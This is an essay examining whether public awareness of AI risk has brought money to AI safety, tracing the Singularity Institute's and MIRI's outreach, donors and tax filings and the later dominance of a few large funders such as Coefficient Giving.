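# Does public awareness of AI risk bring funding to AI safety?

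## What is the claim that awareness brings funding, and where did it come from?

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Charities that rely on donations do much of this work, and since the 1990s people in and around them have argued about whether teaching the public about the danger brings in money. Some expect that the public would fund the work if it understood what was at stake. Others expect nearly all the money to come from a few very rich people, and would rather look for those donors.

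Before about 2013, people usually called the subject the Singularity, the expected point at which machines smarter than humans change the world faster than people can foresee. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did the most to popularize the term. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. Such forecasts are based on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that capability rises very quickly. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) says the explosion begins when machines become better than people at designing AI, because they can then keep raising their own intelligence. Many people who take this seriously regard it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of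 permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects.

The Singularity Institute was a small American charity that began work in July 2000 and changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It was among the first organisations to ask the public for money based on these ideas. By 2010 it was well enough known that readers of the charity evaluator GiveWell kept asking whether it was worth donating to. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) described the Institute's mission as lowering the risks of creating AI that far exceeds human abilities. The Institute had started with a rather different mission, which affects how to read its founders' first ideas about money.

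### From hearing to useful work

The claim that awareness brings funding depends on several steps. A person has to hear of the risk and believe it. Most people believe in many more dangers than they give money to, so the risk also has to rank above the other causes competing for the same money. That depends on its salience, which is how important an issue is to someone compared with other issues. The person then has to give, and the money has to reach someone who can turn it into work that reduces the danger.

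People drop out at every step and the losses multiply, so if almost nobody takes one of the steps, good results at the others make little difference. A video with ten million viewers raises nothing if it convinces them but none of them donate. A large donation also achieves nothing if it goes to a group with no useful plan. A survey in which more people report worrying about AI is therefore evidence about belief, but it doesn't show whether anyone gave money.

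Gifts also differ enormously in size. The conversion rate, the share of people at one step who go on to the next, counts a student with twenty dollars and a software billionaire as one person each. A step that very few people get past can still bring in more money than it costs if the one person who does is the billionaire. Much of the disagreement about outreach is over whether to plan around such rare, large donors.

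Money that arrives after a burst of publicity may not result from it. Suppose a programmer reads a newspaper article about AI risk and sends a charity $1,000 the next day. If she had already decided to give that month, the article raised no extra money. If it only led her to switch from one AI safety group to another, the second group gained but total funding for AI safety did not. Outreach increases funding only through counterfactual donations, meaning money that would not have gone to the cause without it. A charity cannot observe these directly, because its accounts record who gave but not who would have given anyway. The effect of outreach can also be underestimated, since someone who hears a talk at twenty and makes a fortune at thirty-five may donate because of the talk without ever mentioning it.

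It also matters who the outreach is for. Mass outreach is aimed at the general public through media, books, videos, advertising or events. Targeted outreach is aimed at chosen people, such as wealthy donors, researchers or officials. Evidence that one works is only weak evidence that the other does. For example, if a dinner persuades an investor to give a million dollars, that shows awareness can bring funding, but it doesn't show that billboards would.

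### Star Trek conventions and a single rich backer

The earliest statements on the question come from the mailing list of the Extropians, an online group of technological optimists, many of them libertarians, who discussed life extension, nanotechnology and superhuman minds in the 1990s. In November 1996, Tim Freeman told another member, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later helped to found the Singularity Institute, that he knew three people competent to do life-extension research who were not doing it because nobody would pay them. Yudkowsky (1996) replied in *Interim purpose* that lack of money was "probably the major obstacle at this time", and that the Singularity would probably arrive one or two years sooner if Bill Gates were suddenly struck by a vision of it. In this example, funding follows from one wealthy man's awareness rather than the public's.

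In the same week, somebody on the list asked whether anyone had thought of going to Star Trek conventions to raise money for research into space travel. This seems to be the suggestion that Yudkowsky went on to attack. It had some logic, since the conventions gathered thousands of people who already liked the future. Lorrey (1996), an inventor on the list, offered a prototype of his own space drive as an attraction for the stand. But in the same thread he said that a group planning a private lunar base seemed unable to raise any money, despite an impressive website and well-developed plans. His account is weak evidence, because he was at odds with the group over its lack of interest in his drive. Still, it is an early report of people hearing about a project, presumably liking it, and not giving it money.

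Yudkowsky called the convention scheme impractical and inadequate, though "at least it's something". In *Plan in Advance*, Yudkowsky (1996) argued that a serious push for the Singularity should run on venture capital if it had short-term commercial prospects. If it was purely long-term, or too dangerous for investors, a single rich person who had already made money from the short-term ventures should pay for it. He thought anything else was "just *asking* to become a cult".

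He did not spell out why, but the rest of the message suggests a reason. He wanted "hard figures" rather than plans for "a fan club that will someday rule the Earth". An investor asks for a business plan and can walk away. A group that depends on its admirers' enthusiasm has an incentive to keep them enthusiastic, whether or not it gets anything done. Most of the message is about the last step, turning money into useful work. Yudkowsky asked for complete plans of action at every level of funding from $100,000 to $10 billion, along with lists of the relevant researchers, their salaries and what extra money would let them do. He expected that someone with a fortune would sooner or later come to share the vision ("maybe that Netscape guy, Andersson or something"), and he wanted the plans to be ready by then.

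### *The Plan to Singularity*

Three years later Yudkowsky had written such a plan himself. He announced it on 1 January 2000, six months before the Institute existed. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) covered topics ranging from a new programming language to survival stations in space, and included one strategy for publicity and another for money.

He estimated that publicity would need to reach at least 1,000 readers to produce one helpful supporter. By readers he meant people who had read the piece, excluding web hits and subscribers who skipped the page. By helpful he meant likely to pitch in at the start, not just well disposed. He thought an audience already comfortable with radical technology might do ten times better, so he wanted to begin with outlets such as the technology site Slashdot and the science-fiction magazine Analog. The figure is a rough extrapolation from one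 of his own websites. It also counts helpers rather than donors, so it can't be used to estimate how much money a thousand readers would bring in.

Yudkowsky thought small gifts were unlikely ever to matter as much as large ones. Even institutions that actively solicit small donations, he wrote, typically get 80% of their funding from a few large donors. He gave no source for that figure, but he had a separate reason, which was how much money the work would need. He estimated that getting started would cost around $100,000, and that $300,000 was needed to be sure of lasting three years. Proper development teams would cost something like $10 million, and the final stages $100 million to $1 billion or more. Covering even the $300,000 would take 6,000 people giving $50 each. He concluded that no reasonable membership fee could pay for an organisation that existed to change the world. He still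 wanted a way to accept small sums, partly on the principle that "It's Their Planet Too".

That left foundations and rich individuals. Yudkowsky expected to need foundation grants early on, but a foundation usually pays for a project it has chosen, and the work then drifts towards whatever foundations like. An individual can give money to spend on whatever matters most at the time. So his main strategy was to win over one or more backers rich enough that money would stop being a concern, and in time to become the favourite charity of Silicon Valley's new millionaires. His example was again Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Netscape, with a hypothetical ten million dollars to give.

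Such people were hard to reach. In earlier drafts Yudkowsky had planned to approach them directly, but he gave that up because most of them, to preserve their sanity, had adopted a policy of "don't-call-us-we'll-call-you". A few months later, in *The Brin/Kelly challenge*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that the rich live among ten thousand people eager to be their very best friend, and protect themselves by talking to other rich people and to those they already know. His solution was for the donor to read an article and get in touch. This plan blurs the line between targeted and mass outreach a good deal, because an article in Wired reaches a great many people, and nearly all of them would not be the donors he was looking for.

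Yudkowsky wanted to put off introducing the general public to the Singularity until it became necessary or the Institute could withstand a public row, and possibly forever. He recognized that if they waited, somebody else would frame the subject first. But he expected a substantial part of the population to react badly, and perhaps legislators to follow with restrictions on AI research. He thought that if the project could reach the Singularity without becoming a question of public policy, maybe it should, though he doubted that it could because the idea was too powerful to stay among enthusiasts. For talking to outsiders in the meantime, Yudkowsky (2000), in *Memetics*, advised giving an audience enough future shock to feel it, but not so much that it "runs screaming into the night", and offering knowledge and an end to poverty before immortality and wealth.

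So Yudkowsky thought that reaching the wrong person could create an opponent, which would be worse than raising no money. That fear makes more sense given that the money was for building a self-improving AI quickly, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He thought nanotechnology, used in war, was the technology most likely to exterminate humanity, and the plan was for a superhuman AI to arrive first and prevent the catastrophe. In today's terms, he was raising money for capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, rather than for safety work. One of his nightmares was a board of nervous funders who would meddle with the design at the last minute and demand unworkable safety laws.

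A note added to the plan after the Institute opened described much of it as obsolete, chiefly because Yudkowsky had come to think that a small private team could do the job with fewer resources. By January 2001 he believed he could build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. In an exchange with him that month, another list member, Samantha Atkins, asked where the funding and staffing plan was. That year his attention turned to whether such a machine would be benevolent, the subject of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He later declared everything he had written up to 2002 completely obsolete.

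The case for keeping quiet became much weaker when the charity's aim changed from building a superhuman machine to warning the world about such machines. A charity racing to build one has good reason to avoid attention, but a charity warning about them can hardly do its job without it. The change did not weaken the case for seeking rich donors, which rested on how unequal gifts are and how few readers become supporters, because neither depends on what the charity does with the money.

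### The hope that the public would pay

The opposite hope is just as old. On the day he rejected the convention stall, Yudkowsky also replied to a list member who wanted to spread the idea until it became "a gigantic wildfire out of control", and enthusiastically supported the plan. In *Extropian Form Letter*, Yudkowsky (1996) proposed an outline that any member could turn into an article or pamphlet. It was titled "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough" and began with the claim that computers keep doubling in power. He had objected to taking fans' money, but not to making more fans. Damien Broderick, an author on the list, was halfway through a popular book on the Singularity and reported that he and his publisher hoped for a huge audience (Broderick, 1996).

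Yudkowsky defended the pamphlet's opening argument by saying it was "memetic engineering" and not philosophy. Another member, writing as Twirlip of Greymist (1996), answered that the people most useful to reach are the ones most likely to think about what they are told, and that if they find the first argument silly, they will hold it against the rest. A simple message that spreads well may therefore lose the readers who could help the cause most.

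None of these messages contains an argument that a wide audience would give money. Yudkowsky came closest in the plan, where he wrote that small contributions might become as important as large ones in the very long term if a sizable percentage of the public took an interest. He added in brackets that this was unlikely. Yudkowsky still invited the public to donate by cheque, credit card or PayPal when he announced the Institute's tax exemption in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. In the spring of 2004, the Institute used its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), to recruit volunteers for 3 Laws Unsafe, a website meant to benefit from publicity around a film due that July. In the next item, it asked major donors for matching funds towards a $10,000 challenge grant for Yudkowsky's research.

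## Did the Singularity Institute's outreach bring in money?

When that newsletter went out, the Institute depended on a handful of donors. *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson, 2004) lists nine for March and April. Edwin Evans had given $7,000, Mikko Rauhala $1,200, and two others $200 each. The remaining five gave monthly, three of them $10 at a time. If the monthly donors all paid in both months, the Institute received about $9,200, three quarters of it from Evans. In 2012 it received just over $1 million in donations. It had spent much of the intervening time making itself and its ideas known, so these years are the first real test of whether outreach brings in money.

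### Conferences, a website and a fan fiction

Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004. A month later the Institute appointed Michael Anissimov, a volunteer and one of the more prominent voices on the Singularity, as advocacy director, to speak at conferences and write for a wider audience. In February 2005 the Institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and in 2007 it started a blog, a series of interviews and an introductory video.

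The Institute's most visible project was the Singularity Summit, a conference it ran every year from 2006 to 2012. Speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularize the idea of the Singularity, and scientists with no particular tie to the Institute. Reporters also attended, and by 2011 the Institute could cite coverage in TIME, Wired and The New York Times. The Summit was mass outreach, but a conference in San Francisco or New York also tends to attract people with some money and an interest in technology.

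In February 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a community website about rationality, or how to form accurate beliefs and act sensibly on them. AI risk was only one of its subjects. The idea was that people who had learned to reason carefully would be easier to persuade of an odd-sounding danger. A year later he began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial fan fiction that taught similar lessons to readers who came for the Harry Potter story.

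### Where the income came from

In *SIAI: An Examination* (2011), a LessWrong reader went through the Institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009 before deciding whether to donate. Donations had grown steadily, and a few big donors were behind a marked increase from 2006. In 2007 three men gave $323,000, most of that year's donations: PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). The reader had expected "a broad donor base of small donations" from futurists and rationalists, and admitted being badly wrong.

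The Institute ran a surplus every year until 2008, when it spent some of what it had left over from 2007. In 2009 it took in $631,794, and reported that it had lost $118,803 to theft, which was more than the whole 2007 Summit had cost. An intern, Amy Willey, had noticed the discrepancies. The filings for the next four years, from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, separate donations from other income:

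| Year | Donations | Programmes, mainly the Summit | Sales of assets | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $0 | $914,898 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $0 | $946,356 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $332,324 | $1,633,946 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $365,806 | $1,722,383 |

The Singularity Institute's donations rose by 33% between 2010 and 2012, much less than the 79% rise in its total income. The rest of the increase in income came from conferences and from selling assets, which probably included the Summit.

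Donations to the Institute fell by 12% in 2011, even though the Singularity had reached the cover of TIME, programme income was up by more than three quarters, and LessWrong had over 100,000 visitors a month. No other year fits the claim that awareness brings funding so poorly. But the fall was only about $92,000, and a single donor could have caused it by giving a few weeks earlier or later, so it doesn't show that publicity failed. In February 2011, Institute staff told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, that they had brought in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, $250,000 of it from Thiel. When one man gives between a third and a half of the money, annual totals mostly reflect what he and a few others decided, and a modest effect of publicity wouldn't show up in them.

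Small gifts from strangers seem to have added little. In 2011 a member of the Institute's staff complained that its page on Causes.com, a site that let people give to charities through Facebook, was stuck at $9,606. That put it around 350th among the site's causes. Most of the Institute's supporters gave by other routes, so the figure understates small donations as a whole, but it is still low for a page that anyone on Facebook could have used.

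### Thiel came before the Summit

Large gifts to the Institute took off in 2006, the year of its first Summit, but the order of events suggests that the Summit was not the cause. Thiel's first big contribution was a challenge that ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006, in which he matched other people's donations up to $100,000. He joined the Institute's board of advisors on 13 February. The Summit took place at Stanford on 13 May.

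Thiel also helped found the Summit. Singularity University (2012) names him and Kurzweil as its founders, while *SIAI: An Examination* says the Institute founded it in cooperation with them. Either way, the Summit cannot have introduced him to the cause. If anything, his support helped produce the outreach. Evans is a similar case on a smaller scale. He was the Institute's largest donor in the spring of 2004, well before the Summit or LessWrong existed, and he was still putting up money for its appeals in December 2012.

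At about the same time, the Institute also moved to the part of the world with the most technology money, and in 2006 it greatly expanded its fundraising. A charity that starts asking more people for money will usually raise more, even if no more people have heard of it.

The Summit could still have affected how much Thiel gave, or for how long. A full hall and respectable speakers might reassure a donor that he was not backing cranks, and his $250,000 around 2010 was twice what he had given in 2007. But Thiel gave a different reason in a remark that the Institute quoted in one of its appeals. He said that he looked for places where a small amount could make a big difference, and praised what the Institute had done on "a shoestring budget". That reason favors neglected charities, and it gets weaker as a charity becomes popular.

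Nobody seems to have recorded what led Zahra and Cartmell to donate. Their gifts matter for judging the Summit, which cost $101,577 in 2007 and charged no admission. Zahra's gift alone covered that cost if the Summit was the reason for it, but the Summit probably lost money if it only encouraged people who were already giving.

### The Summit as a business

In 2008 the Institute began to charge for admission to the Summit and to accept sponsorship. Costs rose every year, but so did revenue, and in 2010 the Summit made its first surplus. The surplus was small, and the staff who spoke to Karnofsky called the event "(slightly) revenue-positive". Anissimov's *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* put attendance that year at over 600. The Institute reported the 2010 Summit as its largest conference so far, which is hard to reconcile with a plan published in August 2011, two months before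 that year's Summit, that claimed about 1,000 attendees.

Ticket income is weak evidence that awareness brings funding. Someone who pays to hear Kurzweil speak is paying for an event, and may have no interest in funding research on AI risk. The better argument for the Summit, which *SIAI: An Examination* also makes, is that once it covered its own costs, any donors it brought in cost the Institute nothing.

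The Summit was cheap outreach because it broke even, but the break-even figure leaves out staff time. Willey, by then chief operating officer on about $50,000 a year, also organised the Summit. The Institute was paying only four full-time employees, so time spent booking speakers couldn't go into research or calling on donors.

The staff also told Karnofsky that the Visiting Fellows programme, which involved far fewer people than the Summit, had almost paid for itself in donations. It brought a few promising people to live and work with the Institute for some months, and cost about $15,000 a month. This is a rough impression from an interested party, because Jasen Murray, who ran the programme, was among those present and the notes don't list the gifts. If this is right, the programme brought in nearly $15,000 a month in donations, whereas the Summit covered its costs with tickets and sponsorship.

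### LessWrong and the 2011 plan

By August 2011 the Singularity Institute had written a strategic plan to solve research problems in Friendly AI (its name for AI that stays beneficial to people), gather more people and money, and run itself better. Most of the outreach came under the second of these strategies. The Institute expected the Summit to spread its message, raise funds and occasionally bring in a researcher. The plan named three former speakers, including the philosopher David Chalmers, who had gone on to do relevant work. The Institute saw LessWrong as a place to recruit supporters, and it wanted more critical thinkers in the wider world "for use in recruiting, project implementation, and fundraising".

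The Institute also wrote in its plan that the rationality community "has been a critical source of funding and talent". It gave no figures for this and did not estimate how many of LessWrong's 100,000 monthly visitors became donors. It expected its own research to bring in money too, because publishing more would improve its credibility and help it attract donors and researchers.

Yudkowsky went further a year later, in the comments on an appeal by the Singularity Institute (2012). He wrote that he knew of no good way to increase either funding or the number of core researchers without rationalists, and that he had spent "years trying various SIAI-things before LW started actually working". When people said it should be possible to fund the Institute without all the rationality material, he replied that they hadn't tried it. He had a reason to stress the point, because he was explaining why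 donors might also support the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a training organisation that the Institute had just spun off. But he had also watched ten years of attempts, and few others were in a position to compare them.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, agreed in the same discussion that people who arrived through an interest in rationality were on average more useful than people who arrived through the Singularity. Even after hearing the arguments, the Singularity group often reached conclusions about AI risk that seemed "damn-near random". He then listed exceptions from that group, including Thiel and Evans. These exceptions matter more for raising money than the average does, because the audience that the Institute found less useful on average had supplied its biggest early donor and its most persistent one.

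The Institute's outreach convinced Karnofsky of the risk but left him unsure what a donation would do, and it brought no money from him at the time. In 2010 GiveWell's knowledge of AI risk came only from LessWrong, the related blog Overcoming Bias, and a conversation with the Institute's president, Michael Vassar. By the following February Karnofsky accepted that a badly designed superhuman AI would be an existential risk. He still would not recommend the Institute, because he doubted that it had the right team or approach and wanted to see an impressive achievement first. When he asked whether more money would let it do more, the staff said that they had no immediate plans for more funding. Six months later, the Institute's strategic plan did list uses for another $500,000 a year, including hiring two full-time researchers and running a summer programme for winners of mathematics competitions.

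### What the matching challenges raised

Between 2010 and 2012 the Institute relied heavily on matching challenges, in which a few donors promise to add a dollar for every dollar that others give, up to a limit. The first ran from 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011. Evans and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had recently become a donor, offered to match up to $125,000. The Singularity Institute's *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) reports that nineteen backers offered to match the same amount until the end of August. A $100,000 appeal followed at the end of that year, and another appeal, with a $115,000 match, in December 2012.

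Not all of the fundraisers filled quickly. In late December 2011, a LessWrong post announced that the $100,000 appeal was only 20% filled, and one fairly regular donor replied that they hadn't heard of it before. The Institute extended the deadline of its December 2012 challenge from 5 to 20 January. The Tallinn–Evans challenge seems to have gone better, since a donor referred to its success the following summer.

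LessWrong readers evidently supplied a good part of the money. Early in the Tallinn–Evans challenge, one reader added up the gifts mentioned in the comments under Anissimov's appeal and got about $6,700, when the progress bar showed $8,500. Most of the readers' money came from a few people. Some gifts were small, such as $100 from a student who described himself as poor, but someone else wrote a cheque for $13,200. Under the December 2012 appeal, a programmer reported giving $20,000 on top of $110,000 earlier in the year. Together, those gifts made up about 13% of the Institute's donations for 2012.

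Adding up the challenges may overstate the new money they raised. If donors fill a $125,000 matching challenge, a charity can report $250,000, but the backers' half may not be new. Zahra and Cartmell, who backed the summer 2011 challenge, had been major donors since 2007. Six of the eight people who backed the December 2012 challenge had also backed the summer 2011 one. It seems likely that most of these committed supporters would have given much of the money without a challenge.

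Some of the matched gifts may also have been donations that people would have made anyway at another time. One donor to the Tallinn–Evans challenge was annoyed to have made an annual donation a few days too early, promised to make the 2011 donation before the match ran out, and later reported having done so. Another pointed out that anyone could save up their donations for the year and give them in December if no match had appeared by then. The match changed when these people gave, but may have changed nothing else. If the backers would have given their $125,000 anyway, and half of the matched gifts had only moved from another month, then a challenge with a reported total of $250,000 would have raised $62,500 in new money.

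Some of the donations do look like new money. In the summer of 2011 one donor, pleased to see so many backers, gave $2,000 on top of a usual annual donation. The man who gave $13,200 might have given nothing without a deadline. Some money also moved between related charities. In December 2012 a would-be donor asked whether the Institute or CFAR needed the money more, and Yudkowsky answered that tossing a coin would be close to his own view. The donor gave $250 to the Institute and nothing to CFAR. To learn how much a challenge added, the Institute would have had to offer the match to a random selection of its supporters and compare what they gave over a year or more with what the others gave.

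### Selling the Summit

On 6 December 2012 the Institute sold the Summit, its best-known piece of outreach, to Singularity University, along with the Singularity Institute brand and the singularity.org domain. Singularity University was a Silicon Valley organisation, co-founded by Kurzweil, that taught business and government leaders about new technology. Neither side announced a price.

Muehlhauser gave two reasons for the sale. The word "Singularity" had come to mean much more than it did in 2000, when the Institute set out to study self-improving AI, and the money would help pay for mathematicians and computer scientists. Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team, so the sale did little for the Institute's running costs. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), he wrote that the Institute had spent twelve years largely on "movement-building",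 and that this was now "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He meant that the community had grown large enough to contain researchers worth hiring, "if we can afford to hire them". So he thought the outreach had succeeded in finding people, but money was still short.

The Institute took the name "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. The sale required a new name, to avoid confusion with Singularity University, but MIRI (2013) also explained why it had picked such a bland one. In its market research, researchers had said that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The new name revealed little, which MIRI counted as an advantage. It was better suited to a charity that wanted mathematicians to be comfortable putting it on a CV than to one trying to excite the public.

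In 2013, without the Summit, programme income fell from $295,086 to $1,203, while donations rose by 32%. This suggests that the Summit may not have been an important source of donors, but one year is too short to settle the matter, since people who first heard of the Institute at an earlier Summit could still have been giving. The turn to research may also have attracted money. One supporter who posted a cheque for $20,000 that winter called the pivot exciting. The older outreach was still bringing in money too. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, at least four of the major donors in 2013 had first come across MIRI through the Harry Potter fan fiction.

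## How did the largest donors come to give?

Most of the Singularity Institute's money came from a few people, as does most of the money for AI safety today, though the sums are now more than a thousand times larger. Whether awareness brings funding therefore depends a lot on how these donors heard of the risk and what made them act on it.

### One couple pays for more than half

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money it gives away comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it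 committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

For the rest of the field, the best figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that a platform for small grants keeps up to date. Many of them are guesses from public information. These are the six largest funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* as it stood in the summer of 2026, counting only their work on AI safety:

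| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Rich donors whom it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Jaan Tallinn |
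| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

Adding five smaller funders brings the total to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient's share falls from a little over 70% in 2025 to about 56% in 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders also give to one another. The drop in Coefficient's share is also uncertain because the Longview figure assumes that the second half of the year will go as well as the first.

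Coefficient's staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expected around $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. If so, the couple is paying for more than half of the field. Coefficient also advises other donors, so some of its grants may come from them.

Critics of the field calculate a similar share. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a persistent critic of what she calls the "AI doom" movement, published a map of its funding in October 2026. She attributed about $2.03 billion of the $2.88 billion total, or 70%, to Coefficient. Her total combines money already given with money she projects funders will give, so it is neither an annual figure nor a record of spending. She objects to the concentration itself. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported her argument that much of the money behind hundreds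 of groups came from a small circle of donors: Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried.

### Thiel and Tallinn

Peter Thiel was the Institute's biggest early donor, and his path to giving is the hardest to trace. He made his first large contribution in December 2005, ten months after the Institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he lived and invested. The timing makes an in-person meeting a more likely explanation than an article, but doesn't prove that one took place. He and Yudkowsky certainly came to know each other. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a history of the field's donors by Campos and Schiff, reports that Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and that Thiel became its first investor. Yudkowsky had complained in 2000 that the rich listen only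 to other rich people and to those they already know, and he had since become someone Thiel knew.

Jaan Tallinn's account dates from May 2011, when he argued by phone and email with Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder who had declined to recommend the Institute that February. In the edited record they published, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn said that the Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention, and that he put the chance of dying in an AI disaster "in double digits". He compared his position to having a terminal disease, where a person tries anything that might work and doesn't wait for the ideal moment.

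Tallinn learned about the danger from a blog that anyone could read. He has told interviewers that he came across Yudkowsky's essays online and then arranged to meet him, and in one of the 2011 emails he sent Karnofsky a link to a LessWrong essay to support a point. But his confidence in the Institute came from talking to the people who ran it. When Karnofsky doubted that its staff were competent, Tallinn answered that, as someone who had programmed computers for most of his life and had dealt with the staff himself, he could vouch that they were "very intelligent" and understood the problem.

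Tallinn's later giving shows how much one reader can matter. His Survival and Flourishing Fund directed $34 million to AI work in 2025, 86% of its total, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. He also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, and the next big donor gave through the latter.

### Musk, a book and a conference

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how a machine much cleverer than people might escape their control. By then he had been discussing the subject on mailing lists with people from the Singularity Institute for more than a decade, and Campos and Schiff trace many of the book's ideas to them and to his own institute at Oxford. Bostrom put this small circle's argument in a form that outsiders would take seriously.

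Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers in August 2014. The following January he attended a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and shortly afterwards he gave the institute $10 million to distribute as research grants. MIRI and Bostrom's institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year at the time, so Musk's gift could have funded both for five years.

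A public book, *Superintelligence*, was at least part of what led Musk to give. Its influence is hard to judge because he also knew people who were building AI, had invested in DeepMind, and may have read the book because he was already worried. Many other people read it without giving $10 million to a charity. The book could make a rich reader anxious, but someone still had to ask for money, and Musk gave when an organisation whose founders he had met had a definite use for it.

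### How a critic came to direct the largest fund

Moskovitz and Tuna came to AI safety through an adviser. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she and her husband decided not to hire their own staff for Good Ventures. They teamed up with GiveWell on a separate project to research causes and recommend grants, which eventually became Coefficient Giving. The person who had to be persuaded about AI was Karnofsky, who helped run the project.

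In 2012 Karnofsky was far from persuaded, at least about the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), he explained why GiveWell would still not recommend it. He posted the piece only on LessWrong because he believed everyone interested would see it there.

Karnofsky's first objection was to the Institute's central plan to work out a theory of "Friendly" AI and then build a machine that would reshape the world according to human values. Even if the Institute did this, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked its reasoning, he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90%. This was because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes, and the Institute would get only one attempt.

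Karnofsky also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a "tool". A tool shows people its conclusions, while an "agent" acts on them. Google Maps, for example, has no goal of its own. It compares possible routes and shows the best one to the driver, who can ignore it. Karnofsky argued that a very powerful tool could help people solve the safety problem themselves, which would make much of the Institute's theory unnecessary.

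The rest of the critique was about the organisation. Karnofsky saw no specific evidence that its staff were suited to the task they had set themselves. He also rejected some supporters' argument that the stakes were high enough to justify a donation even if the chance of success was tiny. He concluded that withholding money would probably do more for the Institute's mission than giving it. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute, had read a draft and replied that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the Institute had never clearly answered in writing.

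Almost all of this concerned whether money would produce useful work. In the same essay, Karnofsky called the reduction of existential risk "a fairly promising area for philanthropy" and planned to look into it further. So he was already open to the cause when he turned the charity down, and the change that followed was smaller than if he had started out disbelieving in it.

According to Open Philanthropy's write-up of its early investigation, its staff took up AI because the possible stakes were so high and few philanthropists seemed to be paying attention. This is nearly the opposite of the usual hope that publicity will attract donors. Their main worry was that mainstream computer scientists had shown little interest. Karnofsky met MIRI's staff in 2013, along with two scientific advisers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, and met them again in 2014. Between February and April 2014, the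 team also talked to senior professors, including Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and it later published notes of these conversations. The staff read *Superintelligence* and the replies to it, and looked for good arguments that the risk was not worth preparing for, but found the available ones largely unconvincing.

Open Philanthropy's staff then heard about the Puerto Rico conference, paused their own inquiry and went. Well-known AI researchers signed an open letter connected with the conference, calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". The staff were unsure whether the signers really feared losing control of AI. If they did, the staff reasoned, that was a reason to take the danger seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, then the people best placed to examine the danger were neglecting it, which was also a reason for concern. Because the staff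 saw reason for concern either way, the signatures were a weak test of whether that concern was justified. But the letter did remove the doubt that had held the staff back, which was that respectable scientists wouldn't touch the subject.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority, and Karnofsky publicly listed it as one of three important matters on which he had changed his mind. He hadn't fully adopted the Institute's position. The earlier write-up still included his argument that people might build powerful tools before they built agents. But the Institute's influence lasted through Muehlhauser, who had moved to GiveWell as a research analyst by the time of the write-up. In 2026 he was one of two Coefficient staff who recommended a $68 million grant to the research group Epoch AI.

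The public played some part in this, though conversations with scientists he trusted influenced Karnofsky most. GiveWell had started talking to the Institute partly because its own readers kept asking about it, and Open Philanthropy still gave that as a reason years later. Those readers were a small and unusual part of the public, and many of them presumably read LessWrong. Their questions probably mattered more than their modest donations to the Institute, because the questions reached Karnofsky, who would go on to advise a couple with billions of dollars. He would likely have come to AI anyway once he was surveying global catastrophes, though perhaps some years later.

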